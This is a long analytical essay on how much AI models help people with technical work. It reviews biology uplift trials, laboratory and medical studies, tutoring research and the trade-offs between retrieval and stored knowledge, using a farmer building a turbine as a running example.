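Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, seems to be an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8 per cent, compared with 21.1 for the best model alone. This is weak evidence that people and models do better together, because the trial used only 18 of these questions and the lead amounts to little more than one question. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to this set early.

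Having a model made people more confident as well as more accurate. When they said they were 100 per cent sure of an answer, they were right about 45 per cent of the time with a model and 35 per cent with the internet alone, so their certainty was unreliable even with a model.

These results are for models from 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4 per cent on its version of the virology test, on which experts average 22.1 per cent. A novice who accepted that model's answers would get more than twice as many right as the novices in the trial did.

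### Biologists writing a long protocol

People writing a long plan have to identify more of the problems for themselves than people answering a test question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company decided not to release generally, describes a trial with a task of this kind. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published.

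The graders used a 96-point rubric. They also checked 18 critical points, at any of which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic calls such mistakes critical failures, and reports these averages:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
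| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. The size of the gap is less certain, because Anthropic gives the internet group's scores in a chart that people have read differently. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, puts the group's average at 27 per cent of the available marks, while another reading puts it at 37 per cent. The two readings may refer to different groups, since the chart also covers the earlier trial, which had its own internet group of 11 people.

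Six people are too few for a reliable baseline. If one biologist in five were exceptionally good at this task, a random group of six would have a 26 per cent chance of including none of them (0.8⁶). The results for the older models also look noisy. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with Opus 4.5, but the newer model probably wasn't worse. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size between groups of ten.

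Nobody produced a complete protocol, even with Mythos Preview. An average of 4.3 failures across 18 points means that protocols passed each point about 76 per cent of the time. If mistakes at different points were independent, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would pass them all (0.76¹⁸). Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. Even at 1.8, only about 15 per cent of protocols would pass every point, on the same assumption. A model can therefore help users much more than the internet alone does and still leave them unlikely to produce a complete protocol.

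The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote by itself were about as good as those of the people who used it, even though they had advanced training in biology. As in the study of novices, the participants seem to have added little to what the model could do alone. The model had search tools in this trial, so we can't tell how much of its help came from stored knowledge.

Anthropic ran further trials before it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports significant uplift over the internet group, but with only three people in that group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could have changed its average a great deal.

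### Keeping the internet group away from AI

All these comparisons assume that people in the internet group worked without AI. OpenAI told its internet group that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Zhang and colleagues gave people a Google results tab without AI answers and recorded every request to the models on their own platform, but they couldn't rule out that somebody used a model elsewhere. However, most of the people answering written questions were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

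If some people in the internet-only group had cheated by using a model, the measured uplift would be too small. Participants' expectations could make it too large, because someone who thinks they lack the proper tool may stop early. The rules allowed people to finish once they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. When Zhang and colleagues asked the people without a model which of their difficulties one might have solved, several wrote about how much easier the task would have been with one.

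People in an internet-only group may also search less well than they could with training. OpenAI trained its participants to get good answers from a language model, but describes no equivalent training in search. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, professional fact-checkers took minutes to find things on the web that many students never found. Training in search might have narrowed the gap in the uplift trials, though it wouldn't have helped people understand a paper that was too technical for them.

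Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, but its internet group searched the web of 2026, where some pages contain text written by models. Turning off AI answers in the search results doesn't remove those pages. As their number grows, an internet group will get more of a model's knowledge from the web itself, and the measured uplift will understate what models add to the older web.

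### Whether novices or experts gain more

In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. The difference could come from the people, the model or both. The experts asked more detailed questions, which may have helped, but they also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing. The students used a different version, and about 10 per cent of their conversations included a refusal.

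Anthropic's experts had almost the opposite impression of Mythos Preview. The company asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Several specialists independently concluded that it was most helpful in areas the user knew little about. They were impressed by how quickly it could bring together literature from several disciplines, which might otherwise take weeks.

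One of them cautioned that this could be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Suppose 15 per cent of a model's statements are wrong in every field. A virologist who catches 80 per cent of the errors about viruses will see mistakes in 12 per cent of the model's statements about them. If she catches only 10 per cent of the errors about engineering, she will see mistakes in 1.5 per cent of its statements about engineering. The model will seem to her to make one-eighth as many errors about engineering, although its error rate is the same in both fields.

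The farmer has the same problem. If she feels that a model helps her most with electrical control, she may be right, but her impression is poor evidence because she knows least about that part of the project and is least able to notice a bad answer there. An engineer who graded her finished design without knowing whether she had used a model would give better evidence.

Outside experts found this kind of failure when they graded another trial with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had asked ten biologists to produce detailed plans, and in some cases the model had elaborated on an unworkable idea without challenging it. Specialists who tested the model made the same complaint, and added that it stated speculation as confidently as established facts. A knowledgeable user can reject a bad idea before the model builds on it. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 likewise gave more capable help to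 people with more expertise.

Novices may therefore gain most on questions that someone else has already framed well, and experts on open-ended work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who knew the field wrote the tasks, used the right technical terms and made sure there was a correct answer. A novice could paste in the question and accept the reply. The farmer has to frame her own question, and she may not know to ask about her narrow pipe.

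One exercise with Mythos 5 suggests that experts' advantage could shrink even on open-ended work. Anthropic paired three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists with people skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Independent experts graded the results, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

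Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The result fits that explanation, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck if the two kinds of pair were equally good. But six pairs are too few to rule out a modest advantage for specialists. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been with only the internet.

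## Practical tasks tested against an internet-only group

Even with a good written plan, the farmer still has to lay the pipe, wire the generator and find out why it won't start. Most uplift trials end with the plan, so they can't show whether a model would help her with this work.

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in biology laboratories. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

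### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half of all participants came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

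The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

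All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The researchers then blocked the internet group's access to models, including the AI answers in search results. People in this group could read discussion forums but could not post questions or email anyone for help. Four of the 76 later reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

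These were the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Cell culture, DNA and virus tasks all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main measure in advance, because making a virus from scratch requires all three of those tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three.

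The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry the product of one task into the next. But it was also harder, because they had nobody to ask for help and the rules forbade them to study at home.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the main result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would succeed. The internet group's actual success rate was so low that the trial had only about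 a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a floor effect.

Outside forecasters also expected more successes. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast success rates were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the model group, so the forecasters overestimated both how well beginners would do in general and how much the models would help.

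Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that models help at all at about 86 per cent. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, it suggests that a very large effect, such as the nearly fivefold gain that the UK AI Security Institute reported for writing a protocol, is unlikely.

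The model group also got further on tasks that it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. A few people who get ahead at the start of a task can keep their group ahead at every later step.

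The cell culture task provides the best evidence of a benefit. The model group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even with a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 79.7 per cent of the model group succeeding against 62.5 per cent of the internet-only group. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result could be due to chance.

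The length of the trial may have narrowed the gap. In eight weeks, a person with a search engine has time to find a good video, fail and try again, whereas most participants in the written trials had hours or days. Similarly, a model could help the farmer get her turbine running in June instead of August without changing whether she eventually succeeds.

### Why YouTube came first

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The people with models could split their votes among several, so this doesn't prove that they found YouTube more useful than all the models together. They still used models more than any single website, sending an average of 23 prompts a day.

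Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because beginners traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Some of the tacit knowledge that LeCun said text cannot convey is therefore probably already on the public web as video. For this kind of knowledge, a search engine that leads to the right video may be more useful than a model that can describe the technique. The farmer, for example, might learn more about joining two pipes from watching somebody do it than from reading a precise account.

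Between the second week and the eighth, the internet-only group grew more convinced that a model would have helped them, while participants who had models grew less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the difference probably had more to do with the models than with the work.

Within the model group, people who used models more or uploaded more photographs did not do significantly better at cell culture, and 40 per cent never uploaded any photographs. These comparisons are hard to interpret because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success, but previous experience with biology or language models did not.

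### Wrong advice before the laboratory work began

The DNA task produced the most surprising result, because part of it required no manual skill. Participants had to study DNA sequences and work out which pieces would fit together and by what method. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as though nearly everyone knew what to do but most couldn't do it by hand.

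Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, overturned this interpretation in November. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt:

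| Model group, DNA task | People | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 used an approach that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent (12 of 56) under the original coding.

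If perfect advice had given all 60 a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the model group would have had about 25 successes, or 32 per cent of its members, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. If the advice had stayed the same but all 29 with a workable approach had carried it out correctly, there would have been 29 successes. On these figures, bad choices and difficulties in the laboratory prevented about the same number of successes. The first estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

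Wrong advice from the models was part of the cause. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. People with models submitted their first request sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate, so the models seem to have made them faster but not more accurate. The new figures cover only the model group, so they don't show whether its members chose worse than people who relied on websites.

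This failure also has limited bearing on stored knowledge. The participants already had the sequences, so the difficulty was comparing them. A model could know every textbook on the subject and still make a mistake when comparing a particular set.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes 2025 models made and handle badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect that a new trial might therefore find more uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task, although beginners would still have to do the manual work and may not follow the better advice.

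Trials like this one are slow relative to the release of new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. METR recommends running a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

### Smaller laboratory studies

The earlier laboratory studies are too small to support firm conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience of this kind of work, had about three days to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four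 people in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded.

If the model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt about one time in four. The researchers offered expert help to anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the model's effect.

The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the models. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. A model may have learned a lot about laboratory equipment and still be unable to identify what is on the user's bench. This error seemed to disappear with o1, but users complained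 that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the experiment.

Anthropic's eight-person pilot probably ran into a ceiling effect, the opposite of the problem in Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues describe the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, like the Los Alamos and Anthropic pilots, as involving ten people or fewer, lasting a short time, or both. All of these studies are therefore weak evidence against the longer trial's finding of smaller gains.

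The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift is easy to detect. Active Site's experience suggests this is risky, because if almost nobody can complete the task with AI either, even 153 people are too few to detect a difference. The cell culture task was more informative because about half of the internet group succeeded, so the model group could have done either better or worse.

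### Medical decisions

The gap between a model's knowledge and its users' performance also appears in tasks that involve no manual work. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios, tried to identify the underlying condition and decided what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or a source of their own choice. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre describes the trial as the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions (*Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

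On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than people who used their own sources. Assisted novices also did worse than standalone models on some of the written biology tasks, but the gap was never as large as the one here in identifying conditions.

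The models had the relevant knowledge, so Bean and colleagues attribute the problem to the way people and models interacted. A model tested alone gets the whole scenario, but a user may leave out important details. Someone who mentions a headache but not a stiff neck may get a reassuring answer that would be reasonable for a headache alone. The Oxford centre also attributes the problem to inaccurate and inconsistent information from the models. These explanations overlap, because a model's accuracy depends on what the user tells it.

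The models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants also judged written cases, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully. But in the trial, neither standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real users would fare, so a high exam score for a newer model is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

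The result is also a reason to interpret the written biology trials cautiously, because novices in those trials could paste in questions that experts had framed. The farmer has to describe her own case, as the people in the medical trial did.

### Help with mathematics

In a Cambridge study published in November 2026, Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to an expert human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students attempted two 20-minute sets of hard mathematics questions, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 东方财富网, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026). The analysis covered the answers of 149 students.

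The AI tutor may have helped students keep working on difficult questions, but it did less than the human tutors to help them master the questions or reduce their stress. Downes (2026) notes in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* that students also reported an easier time with a human. Ennion and McLellan conclude that an AI tutor can keep students engaged without giving all the support a person does.

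Both kinds of tutor gave hints rather than solutions. This is sensible in a school, but it means the study tested teaching more than access to knowledge, because a model limited to hints can't provide all its stored knowledge. The farmer would be happy to have the answer, since she wants electricity and doesn't need to learn hydraulics. But she too would benefit from a tutor who caught her misunderstandings before she went on.

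### Wrong advice, poor questions or unskilled hands

The laboratory and medical results have at least three possible explanations, which differ on how much better models would help. If the models' advice was wrong, users should do better as soon as it improves. If users asked poor questions, they need practice, or models that prompt them for missing details. If users lacked manual skill, they would still be unable to do much of the work even with perfect answers.

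Manual skill can't explain the results of the medical trial, which involved no manual work. It explains at most part of the failure in the DNA task, since more than half of those who requested materials never reached the point where manual skill could decide the outcome. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still didn't succeed. Some may have run out of time, and others may have made mistakes that an experienced technician would have avoided.

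Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience as a barrier, because the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic skills. The cell culture results give their argument some support, since most beginners learned that skill within eight weeks, with or without a model. The low success rate across all three core tasks is evidence against it, because a beginner who can learn each skill separately may still be unlikely to learn all of them in time.

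The effects of poor questions are harder to separate from those of wrong advice. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the usual biology tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or may not recognise an incomplete answer. The 2025 models' trouble with badly written prompts is consistent with this. Either a better-informed user or a better model might have been enough to produce correct advice. METR therefore treats the trial as a measure of models and users together, and suggests that it could underestimate what people would achieve with more practice or better tools.

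Four hours of training evidently did not make the participants expert users. But the trial offers little evidence that more practice would have been enough, since neither previous experience with models nor heavier use of them predicted success in cell culture. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same model and training only one group thoroughly. They could rule out wrong advice as a cause of failure by giving a third group a correct written method. If that group still failed at the bench, the remaining obstacle would be manual skill or time, and adding to a model's stored knowledge would not remove it.

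## What happens when a model is given retrieved documents

The beginners in the DNA task might have done much better with a correct written method in front of them. Retrieval offers a model similar help, but documents improve some models' performance a great deal and worsen that of others. If every model could use a document as well as it uses its own weights, stored knowledge would add little for anyone with a good library.

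### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose the farmer asks a retrieval-augmented model what it costs to take water from a stream for a turbine. The fee is on one page of a regulator's website, under the heading "Hydropower". Getting from her question to the answer takes five steps, and the system can miss the fee at any of them.

The software first splits every document in its library into passages. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) used passages of 100 words. If a split separates a heading about hydropower from the fee listed under it, the second passage doesn't show that the fee applies to hydropower.

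The software then scores each passage against the question. Keyword matching scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. BM25, a standard formula described in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), limits how much repeated words can raise the score and lowers the scores of long passages. The regulator's page may score close to zero because she wrote "abstraction charge" and the farmer wrote "cost to take water". Vector matching, the usual method of semantic search, turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compares them. It can match "abstraction" with "taking water", but a passage about another country's charges may score just as highly.

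Many systems then rank the passages by merging the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage in position r on a list a score of 1/(60 + r) and adds its scores from both lists. If the right passage comes first on the list ranked by meaning but is missing from the keyword list, it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A passage that comes 40th on both lists scores 2/100, or 0.020, and ranks above it.

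Pandey found that merging the lists did slightly worse than vector matching alone. These are the shares of questions for which a passage containing the answer reached the top five:

| | Questions people typed into Google | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 16% | 16% |
| Vectors | 28% | 21% |
| Both, merged | 25% | 20% |

The library held only about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, yet its passages contained the answers to three-quarters of these questions. For another 500 questions, which were about obscure subjects, no method found any answers.

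In the fourth step, the software puts the question and the top few passages in the model's context. If it takes five and the farmer's passage ranks sixth, the model never receives it. Pandey also cites evidence that models overlook material in the middle of a long context.

Finally, the model has to answer, and it can fail even when the answer is in its context. Pandey asked a model with 3 billion parameters who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, and it replied that it could not tell from the passage. It also named Liam Neeson, who acted in *Schindler's List*, as the film's director. The farmer's model might likewise give her the irrigation fee from the next line of the page.

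### Can a large library replace a large model?

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that looks up similar text as it writes. The system divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens, and passes them to the model along with the text that followed them. RETRO predicted a standard collection of text about as well as GPT-3 did, with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. Some of the gain from retrieval came from copying, because a database that contains a near-duplicate of a passage also contains what comes next. Borgeaud and colleagues filtered out the closest matches to their test documents and concluded that the remaining gains came from both copying and more general use of the retrieved text.

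In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a public text collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and connected it to ordinary models. With access to less than a tenth of the collection, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 beat the 13-billion-parameter version without it on two sets of factual questions. Even with the collection, the smaller model never beat the larger one on exam questions in medicine and many other subjects, which need more reasoning.

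Building such a library takes about 120 times less computation than training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text, because each token passes just once through a model of 177 million parameters. This assumes the usual estimates of two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed removing most of the facts from the model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he wanted a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, which would keep the methods of thinking and look up the rest. He thinks large models are large mainly because the internet is full of rubbish, and that most of their capacity goes into "memory work instead of cognitive work". He would still teach the model a basic curriculum without the esoteric detail, because a model that had to look up too much could not reason internally.

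Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that facts and reasoning separate so neatly. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. Broad concepts may also need many parameters, even if the model can look up facts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, similarly objects that someone just as clever who knew far less would in effect be rather dumb. A model, like the farmer, needs to have learned that pipe friction matters before it would look up a friction table.

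Results from 2025 and 2026 support a weaker version of Karpathy's idea. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that small and medium-sized models with a larger collection of documents often rivalled much larger models with a smaller one. Medium-sized models gained most from a larger collection, while tiny and very large ones gained less.

The most useful comparison comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports scores on 250 questions about a form of nuclear fusion, which two models answered closed-book and then with documents from each of two search systems:

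| | Closed-book | First search system | Second search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (smaller) | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (larger) | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieved documents reduced the larger model's lead from 28.5 points to about 15, so search could replace nearly half of its advantage. The rest presumably reflects better reasoning, better use of the documents, and background knowledge that the searches did not supply. GPT-5.4 without documents still beat Gemma 4 with documents by about 14 points. A quarter of the questions required numerical calculations, which may have limited how much any library could help.

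Documents can also help a model recall what it has already read. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and gave them either new documents or ones from their own training text. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the familiar documents produced 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of new ones, measured by how probable the correct answer became. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from helping these models use information they had already seen. This fits Calderon and Yona's finding that leading models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

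Singh and colleagues also found that a small library, with one token for each of the model's parameters, typically gave 91 per cent of the largest gain they saw. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear limit to the gains as their library grew towards a trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues' largest library had 20 billion tokens, so their result may not apply to rare facts that appear only in a much larger collection.

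### When documents make answers worse

Pandey divided questions by whether each model could answer them without help. The 7-billion-parameter model in the study knew 18.5 per cent of the answers and did not know the other 81.5 per cent. With passages from vector search, it got 8.0 per cent of the unknown questions right, but it also got 51.2 per cent of the known ones wrong. The net change is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points.

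Out of 1,000 questions, the model alone would answer 185 correctly. Retrieval would add about 65 correct answers and lose about 95, leaving 155. Even when Pandey supplied a passage that contained the answer, the model correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer alone, and it gave wrong answers to 41.6 per cent of those it could. The net gain was 4.2 percentage points.

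Strict marking exaggerates some of these failures. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording, so a full sentence with the right date for the Eiffel Tower scored nothing. Accepting such answers would raise the 14.6 per cent to about 21. The instruction to answer from the passages may also have led models to rely less on their stored knowledge. But when Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5 per cent, compared with 12.0 under the original instruction and 19.5 with no passages.

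If k is the share of answers a model already knows, g its success rate with documents on the rest and h the share of known answers it loses, retrieval breaks even at

k = g / (g + h).

With Pandey's figures, this is 8.0 / 59.2, or 13.5 per cent, so retrieval would help this model only on subjects where its stored knowledge was below that level.

A larger model answers more questions correctly without documents, so retrieval can turn more correct answers into wrong ones. But it should also be better at finding the answer in a passage and at ignoring a passage that doesn't help. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly on its own, and documents let it answer 40 per cent of the rest. If the documents also make it get 3 per cent of its original correct answers wrong, its score rises by about 10 points overall. If they make it get 20 per cent of them wrong, its score falls by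 2 points. The effect of size therefore depends mostly on how much less often documents mislead models as they improve.

The evidence suggests that retrieved documents can lower a model's accuracy by several points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested models on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions, with passages from four different libraries. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 82.8 per cent without passages and between 77.3 and 80.9 with them, depending on the library. The 70-billion version averaged 86.4 per cent without passages and between 82.3 and 86.9 with them. Its score roughly held steady with the better libraries and fell by about 4 points with the worst. GPT-5.4's score on the fusion questions barely changed with retrieval, though gains on some questions may have cancelled out losses on others.

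Most of these models are old, and the smallest ones in Pandey's study are far weaker than any model the farmer would use. Preparing the material better can also help small models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) found that they did poorly with a search loop designed for leading models, and better with explanations that the software had condensed in advance.

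### When stored knowledge and documents disagree

When a retrieved document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model has to decide which to follow. Suppose its stored answers about pipe friction are right 90 per cent of the time, web pages about friction are right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 28 per cent of questions, and when they do, the stored answer will be right 64 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.2 / 0.28) and the page 29 per cent. For a question about this year's licence fee, the stored answer may be out of date. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time and pages are still right 80 per cent of the time, the page will be right in 74 per cent of disagreements and the stored answer in 8 per cent.

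A model should not always follow the retrieved document or always rely on its stored knowledge, because the document may contain a misprint about friction and the stored knowledge may include last year's fee. To choose well between them, it needs information about which facts change, when the page was written and who published it.

Stored knowledge can also interfere when the document is certainly right. Karpathy told Patel that coding models kept misunderstanding a program in which he had written his own method of coordinating eight processors. Although his code was in their context, the models treated the departure from normal practice as a mistake and kept trying to replace it with the standard method, which they had learned from many examples.

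### Twelve systems with unreliable sources

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) studied such conflicts directly in *DeepStress* by replacing the search engines of 12 AI systems with a program that wrote a document for each query. They controlled whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the text was relevant and whether it was true, varying one of these at a time. They ran each system on 400 questions under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

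In the least trustworthy condition, the documents appeared to come from known fake-news sites and were written in a dubious style, but their facts were correct. Several openly available systems did not respond to these signs of unreliability. Search-R1, which has 7 billion parameters, answered between 78 and 80 per cent of questions correctly regardless of how trustworthy the sources looked, and abstained no more often when they looked worse. Its answers were right only because the researchers had kept the facts accurate. Systems based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were more cautious. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini abstained in 22.5 per cent of runs, up from 14.0, and at its highest it more often kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 searches.

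Irrelevant documents did more damage, raising Search-R1's rate of wrong answers from 19.5 to 79.2 per cent. Some systems had even more trouble rejecting false documents on the right subject. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8 per cent of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1 per cent with false ones.

Systems with similar accuracy failed in very different ways. The next table averages results over the three conditions in which one property was at its worst. The last two rows result from a score that gives credit for declining to answer when the evidence is bad.

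| | GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, good documents | 83% | 80% |
| Correct, worst documents | 41% | 35% |
| Declined or ran out of searches, worst documents | 43% | 2% |
| Wrong or unusable answer, worst documents | 16% | 63% |

The farmer would lose some time with the first system. The second would usually give her a wrong answer without any warning.

The results with false documents also show how much the systems relied on stored knowledge. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, an established set about subjects on Wikipedia. When every relevant document was false, GPT-5 mini still answered 60 per cent of these correctly, and every system got at least 10 per cent right. On the other half, from a set designed to require long searches, scores fell almost to zero. Rousseau and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran the models with no documents, so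 the correct answers very probably came from memory.

A model's ability to resist false documents is useful, but it makes search tests hard to interpret. A system can score well on HotpotQA without using anything it finds, so Rousseau and colleagues recommend always reporting a closed-book score, measured without search, beside the score with search.

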